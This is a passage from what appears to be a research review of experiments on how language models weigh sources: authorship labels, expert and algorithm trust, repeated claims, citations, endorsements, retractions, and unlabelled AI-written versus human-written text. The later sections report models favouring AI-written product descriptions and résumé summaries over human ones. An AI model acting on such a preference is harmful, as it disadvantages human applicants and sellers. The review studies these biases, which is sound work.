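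Arguments about vocabulary, rule-following and genre changed sides in about 30% of cases, compared with 13% for originality and 9% for clarity. Queneau's versions are often stranger and harder to read than the AI versions, which may have left the judges less room to argue either side on those last two criteria. Even with the most stable criteria, a developer has to swap the labels and compare the verdicts to detect a label effect.

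### Weaker effects on arguments and documents

Labels had much less influence on models in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 505 people and three models rated the logic of short comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma. Each comment came with no source or with one of four labels: human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance.

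People rated fallacies much more favorably under a human label (3.35 on average) than under an AI label (2.53). The corresponding averages were 2.83 and 2.58 for GPT-5.2, 2.41 and 2.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 2.22 and 2.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the models' ratings differed significantly between any two labels. Nahar and colleagues conclude that label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human weakness.

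Their data do show that the models rated comments slightly lower under the AI label than under the human label. The researchers repeated the test with instructions to reason step by step and to act as an expert in logic. Three models, three sets of instructions, and two kinds of comment (sound and flawed) give 18 comparisons between the labels. The average rating was lower under the AI label in all 18, by about 0.19 points on average. The comparisons reuse the same comments, so they aren't independent, but random variation would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

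Among more recent models, an AI label no longer shifts scores in the same direction. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to score the writing in four documents he had written, from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, from "Document" to versions such as "Document from Sergey" or "Document from ChatGPT", and collected 10,944 scores. Compared with a person's name or no name, an AI system's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

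The effects on some single documents were larger than these averages. Changing the filename moved Sonnet's average score for one book extract by as much as 0.85 points, when its average scores for the best and worst of the four documents were only 1.9 points apart. An AI name raised Sonnet's scores for three documents and lowered them for the other. Four documents are too few to show what kind of text scores higher with an AI label, but they do show that a single average for a model can mislead.

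### Stated trust and revealed trust

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes that psychologists distinguish between believing a partner is able, well-meaning and honest and choosing to depend on that partner. Bo and colleagues made a similar comparison in models. To measure stated trust, they asked the models to rate a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music, and to measure revealed trust, they asked them to place a bet.

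In the betting test, a model read ten past cases, such as patients who might have heart disease. For each case it saw a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. It then had to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. One was accurate 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the more accurate one in half of the trials.

The most recent results are from January 2026, when the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Average trust in experts and algorithms was nearly equal, and only GPT-5 showed a statistically significant gap, in favour of the algorithm. However, all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the gaps tended to be smaller when the algorithm was rated higher than when the expert was. In the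 betting test, the models usually backed the better predictor. They did so slightly more often when it was the algorithm, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The eight models that Bo and colleagues tested in mid-2024 had behaved quite differently. All of them gave experts higher average ratings than algorithms, by between 5 and 31 points. Yet most of them favoured the algorithm when they had to bet, often when the ten cases showed that the human was better. The published regression coefficients allow an estimate of how often a model backed the better predictor on a typical task:

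| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models chose an algorithm with 50% accuracy over a human with 90% accuracy about two-thirds of the time. This is much better evidence of over-weighting than a label effect alone, because the prompt included the information needed to judge how much weight each source deserved. The models over-weighted the algorithm even though their stated trust in human experts was higher.

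The two tests gave the models different information, which explains part of the reversal. The models gave their ratings without seeing any record of performance, so the ratings could reflect only general associations with words such as "cardiologist" and "algorithm". A model could sensibly trust the cardiologist more at first and switch to the algorithm after seeing the record. But the added information can't justify backing the algorithm when the record favours the cardiologist.

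A likely explanation is that the older models were bad at counting correct predictions across ten rows of numbers and had to guess. They may have guessed "algorithm" because the task was prediction from data. When the researchers replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models as a group showed no consistent preference between the two, so the contrast between human and algorithm seems to have mattered. Later models could read the record better, so they had less need to guess. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable public attitudes to AI in the training data may have contributed to the change in stated trust.

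A program that predicts heart disease is also a different kind of source from a chatbot. The 2024 models gave an "LLM agent" lower trust ratings than an "algorithm", and the researchers didn't repeat the betting test with the "LLM agent" label. The bets therefore can't show how a model would treat another chatbot's advice about an antibiotic.

### Why the results differ

Newer models might be less sensitive to labels, and the betting results support that for at least one task. But the task, the scoring method or both must also matter, because swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's choice between short stories by 22 points but hardly affected its ratings of fallacies.

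A label effect that looks negligible on a five-point scale could produce a large swing when a judge chooses between two texts. Suppose a judge scores pairs of human and AI texts, and without labels the difference between the two scores averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an invented figure). Suppose also that a human label adds 0.19 points more than an AI label, the average difference in the fallacy ratings. If the judge always picks the text with the higher score, it will choose the AI text 35% of the time under true labels and 65% under reversed ones. That swing of 30 percentage points is close to the one that Haverals and Martin found. If the texts differ more in quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the swing is only about 8 percentage points.

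Tasks differ in how much evidence they give a model besides the label. In the experiments with groups of experts, the prompt gave an answer without reasons, so the label was the only clue to whether the group was worth following. Literary style has few fixed standards, so a judge can always find a reason to prefer either text. By contrast, a fallacy is in the comment regardless of who wrote it, and a record of ten predictions can show which predictor did better. Labels had less effect in these last two tasks when the model could use the evidence, which the smaller 2024 models apparently couldn't.

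An AI label can also suggest different things in different tasks. A model may have learned from its training text that people consider machines good at calculation and poor at creative writing. That would fit the bets on algorithms, the preference for stories with a human label, and the LLM's advantage over a friend on factual questions, but not the LLM's larger advantage on moral questions. No experiment has varied the task, the label and the scoring method together in the same models, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

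The way a label reaches the model can even reverse its effect. Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade one of his documents, an answer to an economics exam question. When the prompt contained the text, the average score was 3.56 without a label and 4.25 with Claude's name in the filename. When he uploaded the document as a file, the scores were 4.77 without a label and 4.49 with Claude's name. To learn how labels affect a judge, a developer therefore has to test it on the documents it will grade, delivered in the same way.

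## Testing how models rank human, institutional and scientific sources

The labels "human" and "AI" leave out most of what a reader would want to know about a source. A patient comparing advice about the antibiotic would care whether it came from a health agency, a newspaper or a neighbour, and whether a journal article behind it had been retracted. Models treat these sources differently, and most give institutions more weight than individuals. Whether they respond to what makes a source reliable depends heavily on the model and on how the prompt presents the evidence.

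### An order among invented sources

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their 7,440 pairs of conflicting invented facts. In one pair, two tables give the same details about a woman named Sarah Kim except for her date of birth. The first table gives October 15, 1986, and cites the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, while the second gives August 14, 1987, and cites no source. The model picks a date, and its source preference is how much more likely it is to pick the first date when the registry is shown as the source.

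The researchers invented sources of four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. All 13 models favoured a fact with any of these sources over a fact with none. When two kinds of source conflicted, the models overall favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then people and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and this order mostly held when the researchers let the models answer "Can't be answered".

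The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

A civil registry keeps birth records, so it deserves more weight than a stranger on a date of birth. The researchers chose a government agency to suit each type of entity but gave the newspapers general names like "Herald", so the government sources may lead partly because they are in a position to know. However, the averages also cover details such as hair colour, on which a registry has no obvious advantage over someone who has met Sarah Kim. Because the sources are fictional and have no track record, the experiment can establish an order but can't show whether the gaps between sources are the right size.

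When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers matched the models' behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and significantly contradicted it in 38. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B favoured information from younger people when facts conflicted, but rated older people as more credible.

### Repetition can reverse the order

Repeating a claim can lead models to prefer weak sources over a strong one. Schuster and colleagues attributed one table to a government agency and two identical tables, with the opposite answer, to two different social media users. This shifted the models' preference towards the users by 34 percentage points on average, and all 13 models then sided with them.

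Following two users over an agency could be reasonable. If each user is right 70% of the time and they err independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 5.4. That is stronger evidence than a statement from an agency that is right 80% of the time, which multiplies the odds by 4, but weaker than one from an agency that is right 90% of the time, which multiplies them by 9.

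Two further tests show that the models were responding mainly to the number of tables rather than reasoning this way. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government. When they showed one user's table twice, the shift was 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it again.

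The researchers tried a prompt telling models to assess the credibility of the sources and to ignore simple repetition. It helped, but most models still failed to return to their original order. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and people. A frozen copy of the original model saw each table once and supplied the target probabilities. The model in training had to match those targets both when it saw each table once and when it saw one of them twice:

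loss = 0.2 × D(original, trained without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, trained with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger weight on the second term pushes the model to give the same answer whether or not a table appears twice.

They prompted the trained model to consider credibility and tested it on government and social media sources that weren't used in its training. When a government source conflicted with a claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government without repetition fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, retaining about 72.5% of its original size. When a government source conflicted with social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government rose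 from 3.4 to 9.1.

This method keeps whatever order the model started with, so it can't help a model that ranks sources badly. It also hasn't been tested on ordinary documents. Software could delete one of two identical tables, but a web page that rewords another is much harder to identify as a copy.

### Recognising the better source and acting on it

A source's type is only a rough guide to its accuracy, so a better test gives the model each source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models this way using 500 invented scenarios.

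One scenario concerns a reference binder that could be in the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Later, one observer reports that it was in the upper cabinet at noon, and another reports that it was in the lower one. The first observer's past reports proved correct in seven of eight cases, and the second's in four of eight. The model must choose the better-supported location for 14:00. The researchers then swap the two histories, leave everything else alone, and ask again in a new conversation. The effect of the swap is:

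P("lower", if the second observer has the better history) − P("lower", if the first observer does)

In another separate conversation, they ask which observer has the better history. This shows whether a model that ignores the swap had simply failed to notice it. On the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, seven models from five companies recognised the better observer almost every time, but the swap affected their choices very differently:

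| Model | Recognised the better source | Effect of swapping histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-6 Sol chose the better observer every time, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice. Qwen3.5-27B barely responded to the histories either, but changing the order of the text shifted its choices by 43.7 points.

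Ignoring the histories can be reasonable, because the trusted record from 10:00 is also evidence. A report from an observer who was right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds by about 7, while one from an observer who was right four times out of eight leaves them unchanged. Suppose the record puts the binder in the upper cabinet and there's a 90% chance that nobody has moved it. If the better observer reports the lower cabinet, the odds still favour the upper one by 9 to 7, so a careful reader would choose "upper" under either history. If the chance that nobody has moved it is 80%, the odds for the upper cabinet become 4 to 7, and the reader should switch to "lower". The scenarios don't state this chance, so Zhang and colleagues use the swap to measure influence and don't mark either choice as correct.

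The recognition scores also overstate how well some models understood the observers' records. When both observers had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie only 0.3% of the time, and when both had equally poor ones, 3% of the time. GPT-6 Sol recognised 99% of both kinds of tie. Qwen3.8-27B could evidently tell which of two unequal records was better without understanding the records well.

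### Separate evidence and repeated reports

The same benchmark tests whether models discount copied claims. It starts with one messenger who passes on one observation. Then the messenger repeats it, a second messenger passes on the same observation, or the second messenger passes on a separate observation that agrees with it. The odds calculation for copied sources implies that only the separate observation should add much support. The figures below are percentage-point changes in how often a model chose the reported answer as the researchers took each step in turn.

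| Model | Same messenger repeats | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, even though the observers' histories had barely affected its answers. Two changes that added no evidence moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 27 points in total, as much as the separate observation did. For no obvious reason, GPT-6 Sol became less likely to choose the reported answer when the messenger repeated it.

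These models handled repetition better than the 13 that sided with a duplicated table. They are mostly newer, and the prompt told them which observation each message came from, which a model reading three web pages about the antibiotic would usually have to work out.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of independence in a second test, which varied the observers' histories and the completeness of the evidence as well. Making the observations independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol's choices in that test depended almost entirely on the histories. Switching both observers from poor to good histories shifted its choices by 94.3 points, so other factors could have little effect. A small effect of independence in one test therefore doesn't mean that a model always ignores it.

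### Restating the facts and adding a rule

A different prompt may help a model that knows which source is better but doesn't use that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt on three Qwen models, all placed just before the final question. The table gives the effect of swapping histories, in percentage points, for the two larger models.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
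|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a structured record | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to count repeated reports as separate support. The models already had all the facts, so the increase came from instructions on how to use them. Organising the facts into a record did little for the histories by itself.

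Restatement also had the drawback of lowering Qwen3.5-27B's response to a separate observation from 59.4 points to 44.8, perhaps because the observers' histories now mattered more. The record brought the response back up to 54.2, and the rule raised it to 73.4. The models answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the question.

Changing the histories never moved the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, by more than 0.6 points, although the rule raised its response to a separate observation from 36.2 points to 58.2. Qwen3.8-27B wasn't among the three, but in a smaller test its choices didn't respond to the swap even when the researchers gave it the exact number of correct past reports. Developers therefore can't assume that a rule that works on one model will work on another.

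### Citations on true and false claims

Scientific sources usually reach readers as citations, and a model may be able to judge the cited claim for itself. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts for testing how citations affect models' answers in that case. The prompts pair true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real or fabricated citations. The researchers compared the models' answers with their answers to the same claims without citations. Three small models answered the full set, and four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. An LLM judge that had the correct labels marked the errors.

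A fabricated citation made all seven models worse at judging true claims. The error rate rose by 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 10 for Gemma 4 31B, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. General knowledge claims were the most affected and legal claims the least. On general knowledge, the error rate was about 77% for Claude and 78% for Llama. Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread of the results) was 1.35 for both, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

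Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. But the citations were presented as support for the claims, so a model that deferred to them should have accepted more claims, both true and false. With fabricated citations, Llama, Claude and GPT instead made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, where errors fell by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. Those three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, so the citations seem more likely to have distracted them than to have made them defer.

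Some suspicion of the citations was justified, because half of them came from a different field than the claim, and the "real" citations for general knowledge were borrowed from science, law and medicine. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so fabrication can't be the whole cause. At least in law, the models responded to whether a citation suited its claim. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and 36% of those with a citation from another field.

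The prestige of the journal hardly affected the models' error rates. The researchers used 480 journals and other venues in four tiers of prestige, and a model's error rate differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers. No model's errors rose or fell steadily with prestige. The wording of the citation had more effect. Citations that opened with "According to" and the source were usually among the riskiest, while those that gave just an author and year were usually the safest.

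This seems to conflict with the preference for high-circulation newspapers. In that experiment, however, the models had only the sources to go on, and the prompt stated the circulation. Here they could draw on what they had learned about the claim, and had to infer prestige from a name. The antibiotic advice could resemble either case, depending on how much the model has already learned about the drug.

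### Endorsements from students and experts

Personal expertise had a much stronger effect than journal prestige. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with one line saying that a person thought a certain answer was correct. The person had one of four ranks, and the endorsed answer was right in half of the prompts.

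An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the clearest results. It answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly without any endorsement, and its accuracy with one was as follows:

| Endorser | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
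| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The physician's wrong answers greatly reduced the model's accuracy and also made it more confident, as measured by how much its probabilities concentrated on fewer answers. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. The physician's right answers helped just as much as the wrong ones hurt. From these figures, a physician who is right on 90% of questions would raise the model's accuracy from 54% to about 85%, and one who is right on only half would not lower it. A model this weak at medicine should defer to a good physician, even though the physician's wrong endorsements will cause some errors.

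The model's response to the first-year student is harder to defend. Its accuracy dropped by nearly 13 points when the student endorsed the right answer, so it was treating the student's opinion as evidence against an answer. That would make sense only if students did worse than random guessing.

Other models did not follow this pattern. On the mathematics questions, even wrong endorsements from a professor raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by 11 points. Its accuracy without endorsements was only 30%, and the extra line may have helped for reasons unrelated to expertise. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write out their reasoning, so the results don't show how much a reasoning model would defer after working through a question.

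Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by changing the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They collected correct answers in the style of an expert and in the style of a beginner, with no names or titles, and computed the average difference in activations between the two. When they subtracted this difference as the model answered medical questions, wrong endorsements from physicians misled the model less. Adding it made low-ranking people more persuasive. A title and an expert's way of writing therefore appear to act partly through the same internal feature. The published comparison covers only wrong endorsements, and the same change might well reduce the benefit of correct ones.

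### Study quality and retractions

Models can sometimes read the evidence itself instead of relying on a title or a journal's name. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they use that evidence. The researchers gave models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and after each asked for the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. The benchmark contains about 96,000 such hypotheses from three areas of biology, and the researchers knew the result of the experiment that tested each one.

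Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones in about three-quarters of pairs, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues measured how much each result changed a model's log-odds and compared that change with how often the hypothesis turned out to be supported. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large.

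Every model's slope was below 1. Without training or a chance to reason, Qwen3 30B had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied the odds by 10, it should on average have multiplied them by about 1.3. The two frontier models did better but still overreacted. In the drug experiments, both gave too much weight to summaries covering the whole genome, which were only indirectly relevant, and too little to results from other drugs that act the same way.

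Training Qwen3 with rewards for accurate probabilities helped, raising its slope to 0.89. When the researchers trained a version on two of the areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed reasonably calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. A learned level of caution seems to transfer to a new field more easily than the ability to identify which evidence matters there.

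Doctors often rely on formal grades of evidence, which range from very low to high, the grade for a claim backed by several large trials. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade clinical claims, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical model could partly predict the correct grade from the language models' internal activations, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But most of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and the signal didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. The activations are therefore little evidence that the models had a general grasp of how well a claim is supported.

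A model that knows a study has been retracted should give it much less weight. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When a model did identify a retraction, the reasons it gave were usually wrong.

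Asking several models barely helped. Of the 132 retracted papers that GPT OSS missed, the other two models together caught only seven. All three missed the remaining 125, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent. Some retractions are less well known than others, which would make any set of models miss the same ones. But a user who treats three matching answers as three separate checks would still be misled.

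The models made the opposite mistake, calling a valid paper retracted, in about 0.1% of their answers. They were much worse at judging quality from the text. When Thelwall asked whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal. The models did better when a paper carried a plain warning. Three papers in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when given the full text, the models detected this in eight of nine cases. Chatbots that search the web could look for such a notice, but Thelwall didn't test any.

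## Testing unlabelled text: AI-written against human-written

Most text reaches a model without reliable information about who wrote it. A product page or résumé may come from a person, a chatbot or both, and the writing itself is often the only clue. In several experiments, models chose the AI-written version of such texts more often than people did. The effect is strongest when a model picks between two pitches and neither choice is wrong. Authorship seems to matter little when a model only needs a fact from a document.

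### One item, two descriptions

In the usual test, a person and a model each describe the same item, such as a pair of headphones. A model then chooses which to buy from the two unlabelled descriptions, presented in both orders. Since the item is the same, a model whose choices didn't depend on the writing would pick each description half the time.

The method comes from research on job discrimination. In a 2007 study by Carlsson and Rooth, Swedish employers received identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. The AI version doesn't identify the author, so any effect has to come from the text.

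The AI-written description may be better, so people also choose between the two descriptions. If people and the model both pick the AI-written one 80% of the time, the model's choices need no special explanation. If people pick it only 40% of the time while the model picks it 80% of the time, the model is probably responding to something that people don't value. People see no labels either, because they favour text labelled as human-written even when the label is false, as *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found.

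### Products, papers and films

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first demonstration with this design, using 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote descriptions of these items, then chose between the human texts and the AI ones. Of the AI texts, people judged only those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table lists how often models and people chose the AI text.

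| Item and AI writer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

AI systems' preference for AI-written text exceeds human readers' by 17 points for GPT-4's abstracts and 53 points for its product descriptions. Without the human comparison, those two results would look much alike. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there is no excess.

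The product test also has the best-matched content. GPT-4 first extracted a list of features from each human description, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For the abstracts, the models read the whole paper and were told to roughly match the length of the human abstract, because they otherwise wrote two or three times as much. For the films, they got only the title and year and had to describe the plot from memory, so their summaries could contain different facts from the human ones.

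The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It used 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and they could answer "no preference". The preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), counts those answers in the total. Leaving them out raises the share of people's choices that went to GPT-4's text from 60% to 65% for abstracts, and from 28% to 30% for product descriptions. This could remove a good part of the excess for abstracts, but hardly any for products.

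The preprint also lists the choices of each model, from a slightly older set. These are the shares that chose GPT-4's text over the human one:

| Choosing model | Products | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 84% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 52% |

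Only the smallest model was near 50%, and a figure near 50% doesn't always mean indifference, because position can also decide a choice. In the 2025 study, GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B the first product 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from helping either author, but it also hides part of the preference. If order decides a share q of the pairs, and the model picks the AI text in a share t of the others, then:

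observed share = 0.5q + t(1 − q)

With q at 0.8 and t at 0.9, the observed share is only 58%.

Both descriptions in each pair are of the same product, so no single choice in this experiment is a mistake. The choices show what sways the model when the products are equal. A buyer would lose out only if fluent writing led the model to pick a worse product over a better one, which Laurito and colleagues didn't test. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), a response to a published commentary, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues argue that the preference is a fault anyway, because the model treats the style of a pitch as evidence about the goods. They also consider the objection that AI systems may just communicate more effectively. The experiment included human readers to test that, and if "effective" means effective with other AI systems, the objection describes the risk the researchers were investigating.

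Laurito and colleagues point out that human writing sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and that models may be biased against these in familiar ways. Models would then choose AI text partly because it lacks such signs, and may not favour AI prose as such.

### A shared taste rather than a personal one

Since the same five models wrote and chose the descriptions, the data can also be used to test whether each model favoured its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices in the study's public records. He took the average rate at which models chose their own text and subtracted the average rate at which they chose another model's. Each model is paired with every other once as writer and once as chooser, so a model whose text is chosen unusually often, or one that chooses model-written text unusually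 often, can't distort the difference.

The premium was +1.3 points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and +5.4 for films. The combined estimate was +1.9, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had about a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points, so a large premium is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question bears on his business, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public counts.

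Asking a different model would therefore do little to remove the preference. A seller's AI-written description should also appeal to many shopping assistants.

Żatuchin also found that the order of the texts can hide a model's strong preference for its own writing. In the runs that recorded the effect of order, it decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, but order decided 72% of the items. The formula above implies that the model chose its own text about 96% of the time on the other 28%.

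### Newer judges and short stories

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones comes from looser comparisons. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. People and an LLM judge rated the unlabelled stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. People rated the two groups similarly, with the AI stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

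On overall creativity, people and the judge differed less than the significance tests suggest. People rated the AI stories 0.11 points higher than the human ones, and the judge rated them 0.10 points higher. The judge's difference is statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. It gave every AI story a 5 and nearly every human story a score close to that. On nine of the other ten qualities, though, the judge favoured the AI stories by more than people did, such as by 0.70 points against 0.15 for novelty. Whichever quality it was rating, the judge also tended to give higher scores to stories that were more predictable to it.

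Removing the label may not hide the author from a recent model. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), frontier models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A model judging stories could therefore recognise the AI-written ones and treat them as if they were labelled. But the experiments with AI labels suggest that it would then usually give those stories lower scores, so recognition alone is a poor explanation for their higher scores.

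### Job applications

Many job seekers now use a model to write their résumés, and many employers use one to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each and had nine models write a new one, of 30 to 80 words, from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger candidate. Xu and colleagues define the bias as:

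P(the model picks its own summary) − P(the model picks the human one)

Before any correction for quality, the bias ranged from 26% to 98% in eight of the nine models. The researchers then used a regression to adjust for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, which left a bias of between 67% and 82% in the larger models. GPT-4o's was 82%, which means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

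These adjustments don't account for which facts each summary includes. In one published example, the applicant wrote mainly about wanting a customer service job and having a friendly attitude, while GPT-4-turbo's version lists the applicant's degree, languages and high satisfaction ratings. The judge saw only the two summaries and was told to consider skills and experience, so it had good reason to pick GPT-4-turbo's version.

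Eighteen people also compared summaries without knowing who wrote them, and the models often chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human-written ones. But the people had the full résumé and judged which summary represented it better, while the models picked the stronger candidate.

A further test handles the problem better by having the models polish the applicant's own summary, with instructions not to add or remove anything. The second column below comes from the published regression coefficients.

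| Model | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |

For GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, added facts may therefore account for up to two-fifths of the original figure. The remaining preference is still large, although polishing can also make a summary clearer.

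Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but a general preference for AI writing would produce the same result. Results were mixed when two models' summaries competed. After the quality adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek's. That looks more like the shared preference in the product data than a preference for a model's own writing.

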